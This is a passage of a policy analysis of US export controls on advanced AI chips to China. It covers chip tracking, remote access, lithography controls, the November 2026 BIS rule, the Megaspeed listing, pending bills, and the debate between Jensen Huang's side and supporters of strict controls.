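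The semiconductor industry's main objection is that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately assured him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

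On 30 November 2026, Nvidia itself said it would introduce a form of tracking, by requiring non-US "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes this as part of a wider compliance push. Nvidia gave no start date, and the announcement covers only one group of customers, but it makes the industry's claim that tracking is infeasible harder to defend.

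The location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is most of what IFP's proposal requires, but not to confirm that a chip is in a particular building.

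### Remote access and overseas subsidiaries

A location check also can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips abroad, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. The 2023 rule didn't prohibit this, even for foreign subsidiaries that needed a licence to buy the same chips. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that such rentals were generally legal, subject to limits on how customers used the chips and checks against sanctions lists. Its smuggling estimate excludes them, so Chinese companies had access to more American computing power than the estimate includes.

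Remote access is not among the five recommendations in IFP's H20 paper. Senator Dave McCormick backed a provision against remote access in the AI Overwatch Act. More broadly, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, on 23 November 2026. By then BIS had issued its own rule on remote access.

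### Chipmaking tools and parts

IFP's low forecasts of Chinese chip output depend on controls on chipmaking tools. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, are the most important of these tools. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can also make advanced processors if the factory exposes each layer several times, though this costs more and produces more defects.

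The same gap extends to maintenance, because the 2022 restriction on US persons does not stop a Dutch engineer from servicing a machine at an advanced Chinese factory. Closing it therefore depends largely on the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make many of the machines.

The MATCH Act, the third of the bills, is an attempt to bring them into line. Faisal says it would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. That figure covers all its sales there, so it indicates how much business is at stake but doesn't measure how many AI chips the machines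 have produced.

Chinese companies have also obtained finished parts. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to acquire more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits, from TSMC. IFP expected the foundry rule of January 2025 to prevent a repeat. That rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, because news of the planned controls leaked almost six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024. IFP took this as evidence that BIS updates its rules too slowly.

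### The BIS rule of November 2026

BIS published an interim rule on 19 November 2026 that took effect the same day. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Unusually, it also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The main provision requires a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across the chips that serve those companies. That equals about 760 H200s or 200 B300s, which is very low for AI development. xAI, a leading American developer, had roughly 660,000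 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies are included. The same test applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and from Macau. The rule can also cover a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Data centres that did so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions."

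A second provision, aimed at diversion, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the chips are for a company with an American headquarters or parent and the exporter reports the sale. This lets BIS review sales like those to Megaspeed before they happen. A third provision makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to overcome the presumption in the January 2025 rule when an unapproved firm designed the chip. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

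The rule does more to close the remote access gap than the other three, but it doesn't close it completely. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company can still rent smaller amounts at separate sites. Enforcement also depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Under BIS rules, "knowledge" includes having reason to believe something, and a company may not deliberately avoid finding out, but an exporter may still see no warning signs.

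The rule does less to close the other gaps. It makes diversion through five countries harder, but the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists don't include a requirement to check where chips are after delivery, a memory-speed threshold of the kind IFP proposed for inference chips, or anything on older lithography machines. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million threshold to be a key issue. The law firm also says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable.

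### The Megaspeed listing

Four days after the rule took effect, BIS moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They now need a licence for every product covered by the US export regulations, and BIS will presumptively deny their applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred.

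The listing cuts off new supplies to the seven companies but does not recover the chips that Bloomberg could not account for. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand is more useful in one respect, because it would also apply to a successor company that BIS had never heard of.

### The bills in Congress

The AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts would address more of the gaps in the BIS rule. The campaign to add them to the defence bill was under way by July 2026, when Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker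 whose approval the sponsors needed.

None of the three was law on 5 December. Their chances were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar chip measure removed.

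## The case against tight controls and the points that divide the two sides

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes tight controls for strategic reasons as well as commercial ones. Among critics who don't sell chips, some think strict controls are worth their drawbacks only if much more powerful AI is close, and some think controls can delay China but not keep it behind.

### Keeping China dependent on American chips

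Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." In remarks prepared for two House committees two days earlier, he argued that if Washington restricts American suppliers, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him as warning against "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

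David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on technology, also holds that selling American chips such as Nvidia's to Chinese companies denies Huawei those orders and keeps China dependent on American technology. On this view, that dependence gives Washington bargaining power.

Huang also told the senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He therefore accepts the goal of a compute lead but differs from Stapp on how large it needs to be and what the United States should give up for it.

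### Whether superintelligence is near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes a conditional case for looser controls. A strict blockade might make sense if superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, is a few years away and requires chips that only the United States has, because delaying China by those few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not close, the same delay gains much less, while American suppliers lose the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also ties the value of controls to whether transformative AI arrives within two to three years or takes a decade or more.

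The Brookings article, published in February 2026, concluded that AI progress had stalled. That judgement is now out of date, because models improved quickly during the rest of the year. By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described AI that builds its own successors without human help as "not yet possible" but possibly near. The condition in the Brookings argument still makes sense, but it now supports strict controls more than loose ones.

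Rhodium Group, a research firm, reports that Anthropic and many supporters of controls think there is limited time to use the American compute lead. They also argue that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough that American companies should slow down, those companies can do so only if China does too. Stapp's post on the H200 does not commit him to either view.

### Delay without a lasting lead

Wessner (2026) argues in a CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and combine them with sustained investment in American innovation.

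Chatham House argues that a lead based on chips might not last. Developers can use better algorithms to get more from the same hardware, and DeepSeek built a competitive model by managing memory carefully and using synthetic data. Countries also benefit from AI only when people use it, and smaller models that run on modest chips may spread faster than the most powerful ones. Chatham House would add other controls, such as limits on who can use powerful models through the cloud and for what tasks. It wants allies to run these controls jointly because companies exploit gaps between national rules.

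Supporters of controls claim less than these critics sometimes imply. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that well-designed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to build and use advanced AI. FDD (2025) argues that the United States can use the time to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and deploy its own AI. That is close to Wessner's position, and the two differ mainly on how much a delay is worth, which depends on how fast AI is improving and what the United States does in the meantime.

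### Do chip sales slow China's own chip industry?

If Huang is right, Chinese companies should buy fewer Huawei chips when they can buy Nvidia's, and Huawei should grow more slowly. Beijing's response to the H20 and H200 suggests that this could happen, but that Beijing won't allow it.

Beijing limited imports of the H20 and at first kept the H200 out. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the possible total below 200,000. Companies could use the chips only for training and had to use Chinese chips for inference, according to the Korean news report *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026). Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck"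 and was still aiming for self-sufficiency.

Few chips had arrived by mid-August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The table compares these numbers with the American cap, using IFP's estimate that Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026.

| H200s | Number | Computing power relative to China's own 2026 output |
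|---|---|---|
| Most that the US cap allows | about 1 million | 158% |
| Total reported in July as Beijing's possible limit | under 200,000 | under 32% |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | about 20,000 | 3% |

Beijing's rationing of American chips supports Huang's claim that sales can take business from Huawei, because Beijing would have little reason to limit imports that didn't threaten Chinese chips. But by reserving inference for domestic chips, Beijing also guarantees customers for Huawei in the part of the market that IFP expects to grow. Sales don't create much dependence if the buyer's government controls how many chips come in and what companies use them for.

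The limits on H200 sales protect Huawei better than they protect the American compute lead. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The chips kept outside would not reduce Huawei's orders from Chinese data centres, but they would still add to the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

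The replies to Huang come mainly from Stapp's colleagues and allies. IFP argues that China is building a domestic chip industry whatever the United States does, and FDD dates the state funding for it to 2014, well before the chip controls. Huang could answer that the controls made Beijing more determined, which the funding date doesn't rule out.

The stronger argument is that Huawei cannot gain much from extra customers if it can't make more chips. CFR says that controls on chipmaking tools have kept SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, on an older production process. CFR calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027, its total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

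The comparison to 5G also has a problem. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that selling hardware won't create lasting loyalty to American software. Brookings unintentionally provides some evidence for this. It says that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, so at least one leading developer has already managed without Nvidia.

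Stapp's side would be right if Huawei kept selling all it could make and Beijing kept limiting imports, even when Washington allowed more chip sales to China. Huang would have a stronger case if customers cancelled Huawei orders, or if Chinese factories delayed expansion because customers had switched to Nvidia.

### Does more compute produce a lasting lead in AI?

Stapp has said that compute is the main thing keeping the United States ahead. The hardest fact for him to explain is how good Chinese models are. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) compared China with the G7 countries and their partners at each level of the AI industry. It rated the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but put the two sides at parity in AI models. If compute were decisive, a large lead in chips should have produced a clear lead in models.

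Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Brookings says DeepSeek's and Alibaba's became popular internationally in 2025, and that GLM-5 was similar to American models at coding and much cheaper. Chatham House concludes that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the chip shortage rather than being stopped by it. But DeepSeek's founder has said that chip bans are the problem for his company, and efficient algorithms do not remove the advantage of having more chips, because an American company can use the same methods on a larger cluster.

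Supporters of controls offer distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as another explanation for the parity. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

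How much distillation matters is uncertain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. None of these sources measured its effect.

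If distillation explains most of the parity, Stapp's claim is stronger than the Rhodium rating suggests. American companies would be using their compute to advance, and Chinese companies would be following at lower cost. But this would also be a problem for his policy, because chip controls do not stop anyone from copying a model's answers. Even if the United States kept its lead in compute, China could catch up within months of each new American model.

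Better evidence may come soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and cited both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If that gap opens and persists, it will support the view that Chinese companies depended on American models or lacked compute, but it will not by itself show which, because the two restrictions tightened at about the same time. The clearest evidence against Stapp would be Chinese models that kept pace after American companies had blocked distillation and the government had cut off smuggled and rented chips.

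National totals also may not show what one well-supplied company could do. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, a large xAI data centre, had in March. Beijing was reportedly considering a lower total than that for all Chinese companies combined. Under that limit, no company could build such a cluster with legal H200s alone.

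### Can the United States enforce the controls?

Huang told the Senate that no company alone can stop smuggling. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. Chatham House thinks the black market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Part of their evidence, in *No Red Flags* (2026), is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

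This mismatch alone proves little, because ordinary servers can take the same route. The price is better evidence, since shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which fits AI servers far better than ordinary ones. But price can't show whether a particular sale was legal.

To calculate what better enforcement would achieve, Rhodium compared the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, a different measure from IFP's ratio of newly made chips. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the government enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

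| Rhodium scenario | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

By 2030, China's own production matters as much as American policy. Strict enforcement raises the American advantage from 5x to 17x if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from 3x to 5x if it grows quickly. If strict controls caused the fast growth, as Huang argues, the advantage in 2030 would be 5x, the same as if the United States had let China rent chips and Chinese production had grown slowly. The United States would still have had a much larger lead in 2027, which would matter a great deal if self-improving AI arrived before the end of the decade.

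For this reason controls on chipmaking tools matter as much to Stapp's side as controls on chips. They are Washington's main way to influence which of the two production columns comes true. Rhodium also says the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental must be closed in both scenarios, because Washington can't bargain over access that Chinese companies already have. It thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two, with the White House afraid of Chinese retaliation and divided over whose advice to take.

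Enforcement has depended on political will as well as technology. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and then delayed listing the company for months. The November 2026 rule seems to have had a quicker effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

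These are early reactions to a rule that was two weeks old. The test for Stapp's side will be whether shipments of expensive servers through Southeast Asia stay low in 2027 without rising elsewhere. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can already legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If Chinese developers just moved to new countries or landlords, Chatham House's view of enforcement would look right.

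### What do the controls cost American firms?

Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI chip market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry." ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts that the United States should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease." Critics of tight controls worry that lost sales would hurt security as well as profit, because chip companies pay for their next designs out of current sales.

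Nvidia's recent results show a smaller immediate cost. H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year. It said Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, Nvidia's sales would bring in at most $5.4 billion under Beijing's possible limit of 200,000 chips, compared with about $27 billion under the American cap of a million. The US government would take a quarter of either sum. Loosening the American rules further would therefore bring Nvidia little unless Beijing also loosened its own.

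Scarcity also reduces the cost. AI chips were still in short supply in December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what it doesn't send to China. This is less true of the H200s it had already made, because American demand for them had collapsed, and it may stop being true of newer chips if supply catches up.

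The controls also have drawbacks beyond their effect on Nvidia's finances. Chatham House argues that frequent changes in American policy have made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, which gives allies reason to rely less on American AI systems. But Chatham House objects partly to the inconsistency, and allies might find a strict, lasting policy easier to live with than one that changes every year. China could also retaliate by restricting critical raw materials, the level of the industry where Goujon and colleagues rate it dominant.

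Stapp's opposition to the H200 sale implies he thinks the damage to the compute lead outweighs the revenue. IFP discusses the trade-off in more detail and treats the scarcity of chips as a reason not to export them. The cost argument would be much stronger if American companies had new chips they couldn't sell, or if Huawei began winning large orders outside China with chips it had developed for its protected home market. As long as Nvidia sells nearly everything it can make and Huawei can't meet demand at home, the losses fall mainly on Nvidia's shareholders and do little to weaken American AI.
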